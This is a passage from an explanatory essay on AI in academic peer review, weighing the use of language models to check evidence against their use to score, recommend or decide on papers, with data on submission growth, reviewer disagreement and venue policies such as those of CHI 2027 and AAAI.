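# AI in peer review: gathering evidence or deciding which papers to accept

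## Peer review, its tasks, and the roles AI can take in it

In peer review, experts examine a research paper before a journal or conference (the venue) publishes it. An editor sends the paper to a few reviewers who know the field, almost all of them unpaid. They write criticism and usually give a score or a recommendation. The editor weighs their reviews and decides whether to accept the paper. In most sciences the main venue is a journal. In computer science it is often a conference, because conferences in that field review full papers and acceptance can carry as much prestige as a journal article, or more.

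Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that can read a paper and write about it. They can now do parts of this work, and several venues have begun to use them. Researchers disagree about how much AI should do. Some think it should find and check evidence and leave every judgement of the paper to people. Others think it should also recommend acceptance or rejection, and perhaps eventually make the decision.

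*Submission policies for ICLR 2027* (ICLR programme chairs, 2026) gives four reasons why the machine learning conference reviews papers. Review picks out the results that deserve wide attention from far more research than anyone can read. It pushes authors to do better work. It certifies research for outsiders who cannot assess it themselves, and it gives universities and funders an early signal of quality when they hand out jobs and money. A tool may serve one of these purposes and do little for another. For example, a list of errors helps authors a great deal but is of almost no use to a hiring committee.

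### The path of one paper

Full papers for the 2027 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence were due by 28 July 2026 (AAAI, 2026). The organisers first check whether each paper conceals its authors' names and follows the other rules. If it doesn't, they can reject it before it goes to any reviewer, which is called a desk rejection.

Three reviewers then read the paper. If their reviews are negative enough, the authors learn on 24 September that it has been rejected, and they get no chance to reply. Otherwise, the paper goes to more reviewers, for up to five reviews in all. The new reviewers can't see the earlier reviews until they submit their own, which protects them from anchoring, the tendency to be influenced by the first judgement or number a person sees. During one week in October, the authors answer questions and correct factual mistakes. The committee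 has those answers when it discusses the paper, and the decision goes out on 30 November.

Journals follow much the same steps on a less rigid schedule, and their editors often ask for a revision before deciding. They also desk-reject more freely, turning down papers that look weak or out of scope as well as those that break the rules.

No single editor could manage peer review at a large conference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) divided the work in 2026. Its 17,886 reviewers recommended decisions. Its 1,728 area chairs, who do the work of journal editors, led the discussion of individual papers, summarised the reviews and made their own recommendations. Above them, 251 senior area chairs discussed borderline cases, and four programme chairs oversaw the process. The conference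 accepted 26.6% of submissions.

Many papers are rejected or withdrawn before the review process ends. At its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 valid submissions, authors withdrew about 5,000 more, and 13,763 reached a decision. The process took 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, a little over four per person.

### Findings and verdicts

Peer review involves several tasks. A reviewer can check whether the references exist and support the claims they are cited for, whether the statistics are correct, whether each step of a proof follows from the one before, and whether the code does what the text describes. Reviewing also requires searching for earlier work that already contains the result and judging whether the paper is new and whether it matters. The last steps are scoring the paper and deciding whether to accept it.

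The ICLR chairs divide these jobs into assessing correctness and assessing significance. Correctness means that convincing evidence supports the paper's main claims. The chairs call this "mostly objective", though checking it can take a huge amount of work. Significance means that the result is new, unexpected and important, which they call "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's shared taste.

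The objective part of reviewing is difficult too. Checking a dense proof line by line can take a person days, and reviewers who are short of time often check neither the proofs nor the code. ICML expects reviewers to read the body of a paper but not necessarily the appendices, where proofs in machine learning papers tend to appear.

In what follows, a *finding* is one specific, checkable claim about a paper, such as that a reference does not exist or that step 3 of the proof fails. A *verdict* is an overall judgement of the paper, whether a score, a recommendation to accept or reject, or the decision itself. An *AI report* is whatever an AI system writes about a submission, and it may contain findings, a verdict or both.

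*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of an AI finding. The AI reviewed a physical sciences paper that presented a method for simulating how molecules move. It wrote that the method's central calculation could break down when the stored examples became too similar to one another. It quoted the sentence describing that calculation, the line of the paper's code that runs it without any safeguard, and a warning in the documentation of the software library used. An editor who doubts the criticism can look up all three. In the same item, the AI also called the gap "a material reproducibility risk, not a minor implementation detail", which is already a step towards judging the paper.

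Findings about a paper, even true ones, do not by themselves settle whether to accept it. Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin made this point about ICLR's reviews in November 2026, as the Chinese technology site 新浪科技 reported in *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026). Pei observed that an LLM can easily list a hundred limitations of any paper, including the best ever written, but that this does not mean a venue should have rejected those papers. Another researcher proposed asking whether fixing a problem would change the paper's main conclusion. If it would not, the problem is an ordinary limitation. Applying this test requires understanding what the paper is for, and people disagree about whether current systems understand that well enough.

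*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer with this bias may repeat a false finding from an AI report, or may not look for errors where the report flagged nothing. The second problem is harder to notice because the resulting review contains no mistake that anyone could point to.

### Why venues are turning to AI

Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to AAAI rose from 12,957 in 2025, according to Paper Copilot's *AAAI 2025 Venue Overview*, to nearly 29,000 in 2026. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that, to cope, AAAI's organisers tripled the programme committee to 28,000 people, almost one per paper. Not every venue can recruit at that rate. Between 2025 and 2026, submissions to ICLR rose by 68%, from 11,603 to 19,525, while the number of reviewers rose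 by 18%.

The next ICLR seems to have grown even faster. In October, the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) posted that it had received 60,000 submissions, and attached a screenshot of another post, according to which the conference had received more papers than in all its earlier years combined. Neither post is an official count. The growth came despite new rules that limited each author to 20 submissions and generally allowed a team with no experienced author to submit only one.

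Journal submissions are rising too. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports figures from ScholarOne, a manuscript system used by many journals and owned by Hansen's company, Silverchair. Submissions reached 3.86 million in 2025, up 7% from the year before, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 33% higher than in the same quarter of 2025. Editors now desk-reject 2.49 papers for each one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022. That ratio should have stayed roughly the same if the extra submissions were as good as the old ones and journals had kept their standards.

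AI is only part of the cause. The ICLR chairs note that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools could contribute much to research, and a field with many more newcomers than experts will run short of reviewers even without AI. But LLMs have made it easier to produce what the chairs call "paper-shaped objects", sometimes for people who cannot check the main claims themselves.

In December 2026, the computational biologist Turner published a letter from a journal that had rejected a paper unread (*Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, 2026). The journal said that submissions had outgrown its "current reviewing capacity".

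Venues have other ways to respond. They can ration submissions, as ICLR does and as arXiv, the largest server for papers that have not yet been reviewed, began to do in October 2026. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) describes the debate that arXiv's decision set off. Venues can also require authors to review, as ICLR 2027 does by asking anyone named on three or more submissions to review at least six papers. A third option is to use AI for some of the reading.

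### How noisy human decisions are

The risk to a venue of giving AI a say in decisions depends partly on how good the human decisions are. The best-known measurement of their quality comes from two experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference.

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. The first committee alone accepted 21 and the second alone accepted 22, so they disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. The rate of disagreement was higher among accepted papers, as the second committee rejected 21 of the 43 that the first accepted, or 49%.

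NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, when the conference was several times larger. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. To see what that means, suppose both committees had drawn lots. The conference accepted 22.7% of papers, so the chance that the first committee accepts a given paper and the second rejects it is 0.227 × 0.773. The reverse is equally likely, which gives

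2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 0.35.

Drawing lots would have produced 35% disagreement, and expert review produced 23%. That is nearer to the lottery than to perfect agreement.

A 23% disagreement rate can change about half of the programme because committees accept so few papers. In half of the disagreements, or about 11.5% of all papers, the first committee accepts and the second rejects. A committee accepts 22.7% of papers, so the second committee rejects 51% of those the first accepted. If papers were accepted at random, it would reject 77%. Many of the disagreements involve borderline papers, and counting these as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16%.

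Cortes and Lawrence also looked at where the noise comes from. They modelled each score as a sum of three parts,

score = quality of the paper + habit of the reviewer + private opinion,

in which "quality" means whatever all reviewers of the paper share, and "habit" is a reviewer's general leniency or harshness. In the fitted model the variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once one corrects for leniency, then, about half of the variation in scores reflects opinions that the other reviewers of the same paper do not share. Some of this may be carelessness. Some of it is what one would expect when experts with different backgrounds judge how much a result matters.

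The 2014 review was good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones, Cortes and Lawrence conclude. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations are a rough measure of a paper's value.

These results set a modest standard for AI reviewers to meet. They also make agreement with human decisions a weak test of those reviewers, because a second human committee would not match the first committee's decisions very well. Consistency is not enough by itself either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly and still be wrong. An LLM that returns the same score every time could be wrong in the same way.

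### A scale of roles

Discussions of "AI in peer review" often group together uses of AI that have little in common. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale to separate them, modeled partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars.

| Role | What the AI system does | Who judges the paper |
|---|---|---|
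| 1. Tool for authors | Checks the manuscript before submission | Reviewers and editor |
| 2. Tool for reviewers | Helps a reviewer understand the paper, find flaws and draft a review | The reviewer, who answers for every word, and the editor |
| 3. Supporting reviewer | Writes a full review of its own, confined to objective matters such as proofs and experimental design | Area chair, with any human reviewers |
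| 3.5. Supporting reviewer with ratings | Adds a score or a recommendation to accept or reject | Area chair, who has the AI system's verdict to hand |
| 4. Full automation | Reviews the paper and decides | No person |

Role 1 is already common. Several computer science conferences have offered Google's tool to authors, and ICLR now does too. A drawback is that fixing a weak paper's obvious faults makes it look stronger, so reviewers have to read more closely to tell it from a good one.

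In role 2 a reviewer may end up checking the AI system's criticisms instead of the paper. Worse, a reviewer who has hidden their use of a tool may defend a mistaken point against the authors rather than admit where it came from. Venues disagree about how much of this role to allow. ICML had two rules for 2026. The more permissive one let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their prose, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The other banned LLMs, and authors required it for 29% of main-track papers. ICLR 2027 lets reviewers use an LLM in writing the review if they disclose this and submit their own first assessment and a full record of the exchange.

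In role 3, the AI report becomes a review in its own right. The AI system and the human reviewers don't see each other's reviews until they have finished their own. The 2026 AAAI conference piloted AI reviews on this scale and left all decisions to people (AAAI, *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program*, 2025). AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, plans to send authors an "AI review" together with the human ones, according to the timetable in its 2027 *Call for Papers*. Roles 3 and 3.5 could both save a lot of work, because people can move from writing reviews to weighing them. At the extreme, AI systems would write every review and a human area chair would only make the decision. Role 4 removes the area chair as well. Jayaram and colleagues think role 4 is plausible in the future, partly because human committees disagree so much, but they warn that it could narrow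 the range of opinion in a field.

The dispute is over the step from role 3 to role 3.5, where the AI gives a rating. Formally the step is small, since a person still makes the decision in both roles. But in role 3 the AI report is meant to consist of findings, and an area chair who doubts one can check it against the paper. A rating can't be checked this way, so the area chair can only trust it, ignore it, or review the paper again. At ICML 2026 each area chair had about 14 papers to handle. Under that kind of load, automation bias could lead area chairs to follow the AI's recommendations by default, so that the AI in effect makes the decision even though no one chose to automate it.

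## The case for leaving judgement to people and evidence to AI

Many researchers who want AI in peer review don't want it to rate papers. *AI Should Verify, Not Judge, Scientific Work*, a 2026 ICML position paper, opposes replacing peer review with AI reviewers and recommends AI tools mainly for verifying claims. ICML position papers argue for a view instead of reporting a result. The tools would be mainly for authors, who can use them while preparing the manuscript.

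Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction within the review process in *Rejoinder*, their reply to comments on an experiment at ICML 2023 in which authors ranked their own submissions to help correct noisy review scores. They want AI to support "bounded and auditable tasks, while humans remain accountable for the final judgment". One of the commentators, Xiao-Li Meng, had suggested that AI could organise information, retrieve context, check consistency and point out possible omissions, while people interpret the science and make the recommendation. Borrowing Meng's formulation, Su and colleagues write that AI should "raise the floor, not set the bar", meaning that it should help catch faults that no published paper should have, while people decide how good a paper must be to be accepted.

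The papers chairs of CHI 2027, the main conference on human-computer interaction, promise that no AI system will accept or reject a paper. They state the principle as "assistance is not authority" in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

### Findings that people can check

The most practical argument for this position is that checking a finding usually takes much less work than making it. Confirming that one reference does not exist takes a few minutes, whereas looking up every reference in a long paper can take an afternoon. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) severely criticise AI reviewing in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, but they accept that AI may suit tasks like spotting invented references, because people can quickly validate the results. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First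 AI* (2026) argues more generally that AI is most credible as a verifier when it leaves "inspectable evidence trails". One of its examples is SciCoQA, a project that audits whether a paper's code matches its text.

Some findings save much less time because they are hard to check. An area chair who reads that step 3 of a proof fails may need hours to check the claim, and if it is false the tool has wasted those hours. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2025 report of false positive rates as high as 35% for error-detection tools, and conclude that such tools may be good enough for authors but not yet for influencing reviewers. This supports giving the tools first to authors, who know their own paper and can dismiss a false alarm faster than anyone else. Missed errors are a different problem, because a report that lists no errors gives its reader nothing to check.

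Defenders of AI verdicts can reply that people can check scores too, but only over many papers. Nobody can verify a forecast of a 70% chance of rain from one day's weather, but a year of forecasts shows whether to trust the forecaster. Scores are harder to check than forecasts because, as Baumann and colleagues point out, no ground truth for paper quality exists. The obvious substitute is a human committee's decision, which the NeurIPS experiments showed to be a weak test. A good long-run record would also be little help to an author who believes that one particular score is wrong.

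*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* adds an argument about incentives. Authors can spend their time making a paper right or making it look right, and a venue that rarely checks claims rewards the second. A simple inequality, much cruder than the paper's own model, shows the effect. Suppose an extra day on substance raises the chance of acceptance by *a* if the venue checks the paper's claims, and an extra day on presentation raises it by *b* if the venue does not. If the venue checks a share *c* of papers, substance pays better only when

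*ca* > (1 − *c*)*b*.

With *a* and *b* equal, the venue must check more than half of its papers. AI that verifies claims raises *c*. AI that imitates reviewers' opinions only adds more judgements based on appearance, and authors can learn to please it. Baumann and colleagues raised AI reviewers' scores just by having an LLM rewrite the papers. This argument against imitation doesn't cover every AI verdict, because a system that thoroughly verified a paper's claims and then scored the paper would also raise *c*.

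### Findings that authors can answer

If an AI report wrongly states that a paper omits a comparison, the author can point to the page that contains it, and the area chair can see who is right. An author given only a score of 4 out of 10 has no specific claim to refute. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that this kind of checking will matter even if AI becomes a much stronger verifier, because researchers and institutions must be able to "understand and contest the evidence".

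Authors can question a human reviewer and sometimes persuade one. In *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* (2026), Bhardwaj, who teaches at the University of Bath's management school, asks what it would mean to persuade a bot and whether authors would try as hard. If they didn't, review might become worse at improving papers.

Machines do not obviously do worse here. An LLM can read a rebuttal and revise its score in seconds, and it has no pride to protect. A human reviewer who writes only "not novel enough" gives the author no more to respond to than a bare score does. The important test is whether the system changes its score in response to good arguments but not bad ones, which experiments can measure. The argument is therefore a clearer case for giving reasons with scores than for preferring people to machines. It is also weaker early in the process, when authors often cannot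 reply to any reviewer, human or AI, as with papers that AAAI rejects after the first round of reviews.

### Who answers for the decision

Acceptance decisions affect careers and the record that other researchers build on, so someone should be able to explain them and take the blame for careless ones. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, an ICML position paper mainly about AI systems that do research, notes that science's earlier safeguards assumed human contributors whom others could question and sanction. Bhardwaj applies the same worry to reviewing, where the editor, the publisher and the system's vendor could each disclaim responsibility if an AI output effectively causes a paper's rejection.

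But human reviewers hardly answer for their judgements either. Authors usually don't know who they are, and a reviewer who turns down an important paper rarely suffers for it. The penalties venues impose are mostly for misconduct, not poor judgement. CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* threatens to reject the submissions of anyone who promises reviews and fails to deliver them, and ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers after catching reviewers who had broken its rule against LLMs.

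This reply works against a claim about reviewers, but editors hold most of the responsibility in peer review. CHI publishes the names of its programme committee, and an associate chair, its equivalent of an area chair, chooses each paper's reviewers and writes the report on which the first-round outcome is based. An editor who follows an AI recommendation has still made the decision. The accountability argument therefore rules out full automation (role 4 on the scale above), where no person decides. Ruling out AI ratings as well (role 3.5) requires the further premise that an editor who can't give reasons for a decision hasn't really taken responsibility for it. That premise seems right to many people. It would rule out merely passing on a number, but would still allow an editor to read the AI system's reasons, check them and agree.

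### Importance, novelty and taste

Su and colleagues argue that automated scoring would lose something central to scientific communication, because people write research for other people to interpret and build on. Members of a field also know context that is hard to reconstruct from a paper's text.

*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* discusses a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and Dinghuai Zhang to have authors rate their papers separately for qualities such as novelty, rigour and likely impact. One paper may be technically imperfect but unusually creative, and another may be rigorous but incremental. Two experts could agree on every fact about both papers and still disagree about which deserves a place, because they want different things from the conference. *AI-Native Academia* therefore treats importance as separate from correctness, and raises the question of whom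 the work is important to.

*Ignore the Writing* (2026) would build the whole process around this division. Reviewers would read a short brief and judge whether the research is worth pursuing, while machines would verify the experimental record in an appendix, for example by rerunning the analysis. An obvious concern is that reviewers would reward an exciting pitch. *Ignore the Writing* responds that a paper must pass both checks, and that rerunning an analysis tests rigour far better than "a tired reviewer skimming a methods section on faith".

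However, if every paper must pass a machine check, a paper whose appendix is wrongly failed will be rejected unless a person reviews the failure. The proposal does not specify who would audit the verifiers. "Let machines verify" can thus mean either that AI gives its findings to a person who decides, as Su and colleagues and the CHI chairs want, or that a failed check is enough to reject the paper.

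People who hold this position also disagree about which judgements should be left to people. Su and colleagues include validity among the judgements that resist automated scoring, whereas the ICLR chairs call correctness "mostly objective". Assessing novelty takes both evidence and judgement. A search can show whether an earlier paper already contains the result, but people have to judge whether the difference from earlier work is large enough to matter.

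The best objection to keeping AI scores out comes from Su and colleagues' own account of peer review. Like Cortes and Lawrence, they treat review scores as noisy measurements of a paper's quality. An AI score would then be one more noisy measurement, and a statistician would normally give it some weight if it carried information the other scores lacked. Su and colleagues call for systems that combine "imperfect human and machine-generated signals".

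Baumann and colleagues argue that accepting a paper is partly a choice and not only an estimate of its quality. They say research communities use peer review to shape the direction of their field together, and that delegating this entirely to AI would be "a risky transfer of powers". Better predictions would not answer this objection, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't remove the need for an election. How much weight the objection deserves depends on how much of a typical decision is about the field's direction and how much is about the paper's quality.

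### Different failures

Cox and colleagues warn against comparing AI assistance with a perfect human process, since no such process exists. They cite GPTZero, a company known for software that detects AI-written text, which found apparently nonexistent references in NeurIPS and ICLR papers that human reviewers had passed. Cox and colleagues conclude that "humans and automated systems fail in different ways", not that the software is the better reviewer.

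*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems that write whole reviews were largely insensitive to faulty reasoning. Newer models may do better, but a fluent review doesn't prove that its writer followed the argument.

To see why different failures are useful, suppose a reviewer misses 60% of serious errors and a tool misses 50%. If their misses are unrelated, the two together miss

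0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3,

or 30%. If the errors that defeat the tool also defeat the reviewer, the pair misses 50%, no better than the tool alone. The pair also misses 50% if the reviewer stops looking for errors because the tool has already looked. The benefit depends on a person who still reads the paper properly.

If AI reviewers help with findings because they fail differently from humans, though, they should help with scores for the same reason. A fifth score from a reviewer with unusual blind spots could improve the average of four human scores. Baumann and colleagues answer that human errors partly cancel out because reviewers have different expertise, while AI systems trained on similar data tend to share errors. A trick that impresses one human reviewer may fail with the next, but the same rewriting strategy can raise scores across several models. This is a good reason not to replace a human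 panel with a panel of AI systems, but a much weaker reason to refuse a single AI opinion alongside the human ones.

### How CHI 2027 divided the work

CHI received 6,730 complete submissions for its 2026 conference. According to *Insights Into the Program Committee* (Grootjen and Matviienko, 2026), the 2027 programme committee has six papers chairs, 57 subcommunity chairs and 642 associate chairs. The number of associate chairs fell from 1,109 a year earlier, mainly because one associate chair now manages each paper in full review, with three external reviewers. Each associate chair handles about 15 papers.

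Cox and colleagues admit that promising a "human in the loop" isn't enough. A person is a safeguard only if the venue makes clear what the system produces, who sees it, what they should do with it and what happens when they disagree with it. The table covers most of these points for the four tools that CHI planned.

| Tool | What it produces | Who sees it | What a person must do next |
|---|---|---|---|
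| Completeness check | A report on missing or invalid information about the paper and the authors who will review for the conference | The authors | Fix any problems within a short window |
| Matching | Three suggested reviewers for each paper | The associate chair | Accept them or find others with better expertise |
| Desk-reject support | Flags on papers that the conference may want to reject unread | Subcommunity and associate chairs | Check each flagged paper and decide |
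| Rubric report (not used) | An assessment of originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity | The associate chair | Read the paper with the report and form a judgement; a subcommunity chair and a papers chair then confirm any rejection |

The completeness check comes closest to the ideal of a checkable finding, because authors can correct a problem before it counts against them. Desk-reject support is harder to classify. Some grounds for desk rejection are mechanical, such as the wrong template or an author's name left in the text. Others take judgement, such as sloppiness or a failure to place the work in the field's literature, and an AI that flags a paper on one of those grounds is already making a small judgement about it.

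The rubric report would have consisted entirely of judgements. CHI 2026 (2025) had introduced "assisted desk rejects", handled by its chairs, to reduce the load on reviewers. Under the plan for 2027, an AI report would have pointed associate chairs to papers they should consider for rejection at this stage. Three people would still have backed each rejection. But the AI system would have chosen which papers to flag, and associate chairs would have had its assessment in hand while reading them, with an obvious risk that it would anchor their own judgement.

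On 27 August 2026, Crichton (2026) expressed surprise that associate chairs would read AI-generated summaries "in order to desk-reject 40-50% of submissions", though the published process also required them to read the paper. The same day, Echtler (2026) asked the organisers to publish the rubric or prompt and name the model. Two days later, the chairs' post listed the rubric report as "not used in CHI 2027 peer review", but the timing doesn't show that the criticism caused the change.

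The rule that people make every consequential decision would have allowed the rubric report, but a stricter rule that AI should not rate papers at all would not. AAAI followed the stricter rule in its 2026 pilot, in which the AI reviews contained no ratings or recommendations.

### Keeping AI out of reviewing

Baumann and colleagues go further than AAAI, arguing that today's AI systems should not produce reviews at all, with or without a score. They say any future system must preserve the variety of expert opinion on a panel, and authors must not be able to raise its scores without improving the science. In the team's experiments, current systems met neither condition.

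They also want three things from any AI tool that a venue uses at scale:

- tests in which people actively try to manipulate it
- validated accuracy, with an acceptable rate of false alarms
- publication of its prompts, its model version and the way it fits into the process

The last is essentially what Echtler asked CHI for. They argue that even a system that passed all of this would not be ready to take over reviewing until the community had decided who is accountable and how much oversight to give up. They cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

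One could object that human reviewing has never passed tests like these, and that AI will probably improve. Baumann and colleagues reply that future progress is no reason to deploy a system that fails today. This is fair, but their evidence counts more against replacing reviewers than against adding an AI report. If human reviewers submit their reviews before they see the AI report, their opinions stay varied. In *How Should We Responsibly Adopt LLMs in the Peer Review Process?*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) take a position close to this middle one, criticising the habit of using LLMs mainly to generate review text and preferring uses that keep human expertise central.

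Bhardwaj would object to AI judging papers however well it performed in tests, because he sees review as one of the few places left where members of a scientific community talk to one another. A peer takes part in the field's disputes, cares whether a claim is true and can feel embarrassed at being wrong. An LLM has no such stake, so in his view it can imitate a referee's report but can't take part in the conversation. He would let AI do no more than "help with the paperwork".

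Even if much of this is true, AI can still be useful to reviewers. A system can correctly spot a missing reference without caring about the field. Having no stake in the field also means it has no rival to hold back, and Bhardwaj concedes that ego and personal gain distort human reviews. His argument is much stronger against AI verdicts, since he thinks only a member of the field can decide whether to admit a paper to its shared conversation. He also warns that the line between assistance and authorship is thin, and a reviewer who pastes in an AI draft with light edits has already blurred it.

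A complete ban would be hard to enforce, because venues can't reliably detect AI-written reviews. FAccT, the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, prohibited LLMs for the core tasks of reviewing in 2025. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced "clearer boundaries for AI assistance in reviewing" and replaced a ban on AI-generated text in papers with a requirement to disclose it.

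As an alternative, Bhardwaj proposes investing in human reviewing through training, recognition and realistic expectations. Venues can also make the supply of reviews grow with the number of papers. CHI 2027 requires each submission's authors to contribute four reviews, while a paper in full review needs only three from outside the committee. In principle, this provides enough reviews however many papers are submitted. But the people who owe reviews may lack the expertise to write them, and CHI keeps an emergency board of experienced reviewers to replace reviews that don't arrive on time.

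## The case for letting AI recommend or decide

At most venues, the alternative to an AI verdict is a verdict from whichever reviewers the editor could find in time. People who would let AI recommend or decide think it should be judged against those reviewers, and that the reviewers compare poorly.

In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues collect evidence on how well human reviewers perform. In a 1998 experiment, researchers planted eight weaknesses in a medical paper. Reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none. Later studies got similar results, and training reviewers helped only slightly and briefly. Reviewers also disagree about what to accept. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, journal reviewers average about 0.17. At one computer science conference where reviewers could see who wrote each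 paper, the odds of a favourable recommendation were 1.63 times as high for famous authors.

In *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, Kohane predicts that AI will review better than most current reviewers. Kohane edits *NEJM AI*, a medical journal that has already tried AI reviewers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues conclude more cautiously from the same failings that supervised AI could help without displacing human judgement. Their caution seems right for verdicts. Reviewers who miss six out of eight errors need help finding them, and a tool can provide that help by listing its findings without giving a verdict.

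Human reviewers in machine learning already use AI. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) cites an analysis which estimated that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 outright. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ICLR 2024 which found that papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than comparable papers without one, and 4.9 points more likely among borderline papers. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a 2026 discussion paper in the journal *Management Science*, calls this hidden use "shadow AI". With an official system, the venue would at least know which model and instructions had influenced a decision, though reviewers could still consult their own tools in private.

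### The same standard for every paper

The NeurIPS experiments showed that whether a paper is accepted depends partly on which committee reviews it. An AI system can apply one set of criteria to all 20,000 submissions without getting tired. Hoch, who runs publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, makes a limited version of this argument in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*. Hoch notes that human reviewers vary in how carefully they check references, statistics and data sharing, and that AI could help journals enforce their policies more evenly. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to assessments of whole papers.

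A venue can also audit an AI verdict in ways that it can't audit a person's. Boos would store the exact instructions, model version, settings and time of every review. With that record, a venue could rerun the system on the same paper with a different university on the title page and see whether the score changed. The same test wouldn't work on a human reviewer, who would remember the first reading.

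AI systems aren't automatically consistent, however. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which models reviewed published papers with known errors and rarely found the same error twice in repeated runs. A venue can average several runs, but it still has to choose the standard that the system applies. Sahu and colleagues gave one model different reviewing personalities. It leaned heavily towards rejection when told to be critical and accepted too much when told to be permissive, though either version would apply its standard to all papers alike.

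The more serious problem is that a consistent system repeats its mistakes. Take a good but unusual paper that has a 40% chance with any one human committee. If its authors try three venues, and the committees judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78.

If all three venues rely on the same AI system and it undervalues papers of that kind, the second and third attempts barely improve the paper's chances. There is some reason to expect this mistake. According to a summary in Scalene (2025), a newsletter on AI and peer review, Giorgio Gilestro thinks AI can help validate routine science but can't recognise work that questions the principles of its field.

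Noise also lets weak papers in. A weak paper with a 10% chance at each venue has a 27% chance of getting into at least one of three, and a consistent system would stop more of these. A single venue that experiments with AI ratings takes a fairly small risk with unusual papers, because their authors can submit elsewhere. The risk becomes large if most venues in a field adopt the same model.

### When submissions approach capacity

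AI reviews are fast and cheap. AAAI's 2026 pilot produced reviews for 22,977 papers in less than a day, and Boos's proposed models could each run on one high-end consumer graphics card. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an estimate that human reviewers spent well over 100 million hours on reviews in 2020.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* uses a simple model of a queue to show why the hours matter. If λ papers arrive each month and the journal can handle μ, the average wait is

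*T* = 1/(μ − λ).

The average wait grows slowly at first and then very steeply as the submission rate λ approaches the review capacity μ. Submissions to *Management Science* rose 22%, from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025. A journal running at 80% of its capacity before such a rise would end up at 97%, and its average wait would grow more than sevenfold. Editors can prevent this by giving reviewers less time for each paper, but then the reviews get worse, so the alternative to an AI rating may be a hurried human rating.

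Funders face the same pressure. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025.

The model also shows how an AI reviewer that is worse than the human ones could still improve decisions. It treats each review as an estimate of the paper's quality, with some error. In one example, three reviewers who are short of time each have an error variance of 1.43, so their average has a variance of 1.43/3 ≈ 0.476. The journal then drops one reviewer and gives the other two the spare time, which reduces their individual variance to 1.197. Both also read an AI report with a variance of 2.0 and give it a fifth of the weight in their scores. The variance of their average is

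0.2² × 2.0 + 0.8² × 1.197/2 ≈ 0.463.

This is slightly better than before, even though the AI system is less accurate than any of the people.

By the same formula, two reviewers with the AI report do better than the original three only if they give the report between about 15% and 31% of the weight. Keeping all three reviewers and adding the AI report would bring the variance down to 0.385, so dropping one makes sense only if reviewers are hard to find, as they often are. At five journals published by Elsevier, the share of people who agreed to review fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017. The variance formula also depends on the AI system's errors averaging out to zero, which they would not do if the system undervalued a whole kind of paper.

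Despite this result, *Fighting Fire with Fire* would prohibit the AI system from recommending acceptance or rejection, because a recommendation could anchor human reviewers. It proposes that the AI system write a structured critique, authors respond to it, and human reviewers then read both. This proposal fits poorly with the mathematics, which treats the AI report as an estimate of overall quality. A critique without a rating could also save reviewers time, so the capacity argument supports AI verdicts in particular only if they let experts skip some papers altogether.

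### Sorting papers before experts read them

In a triage system, AI would pick out the clearly weak submissions so that experts could spend their time on the rest, especially the borderline papers. Howard Bauchner, a former editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, supports a mild form of this. In Boston University's *Artificial intelligence is the future of peer review*, he recommends an initial AI review to help editors choose which papers to send to reviewers.

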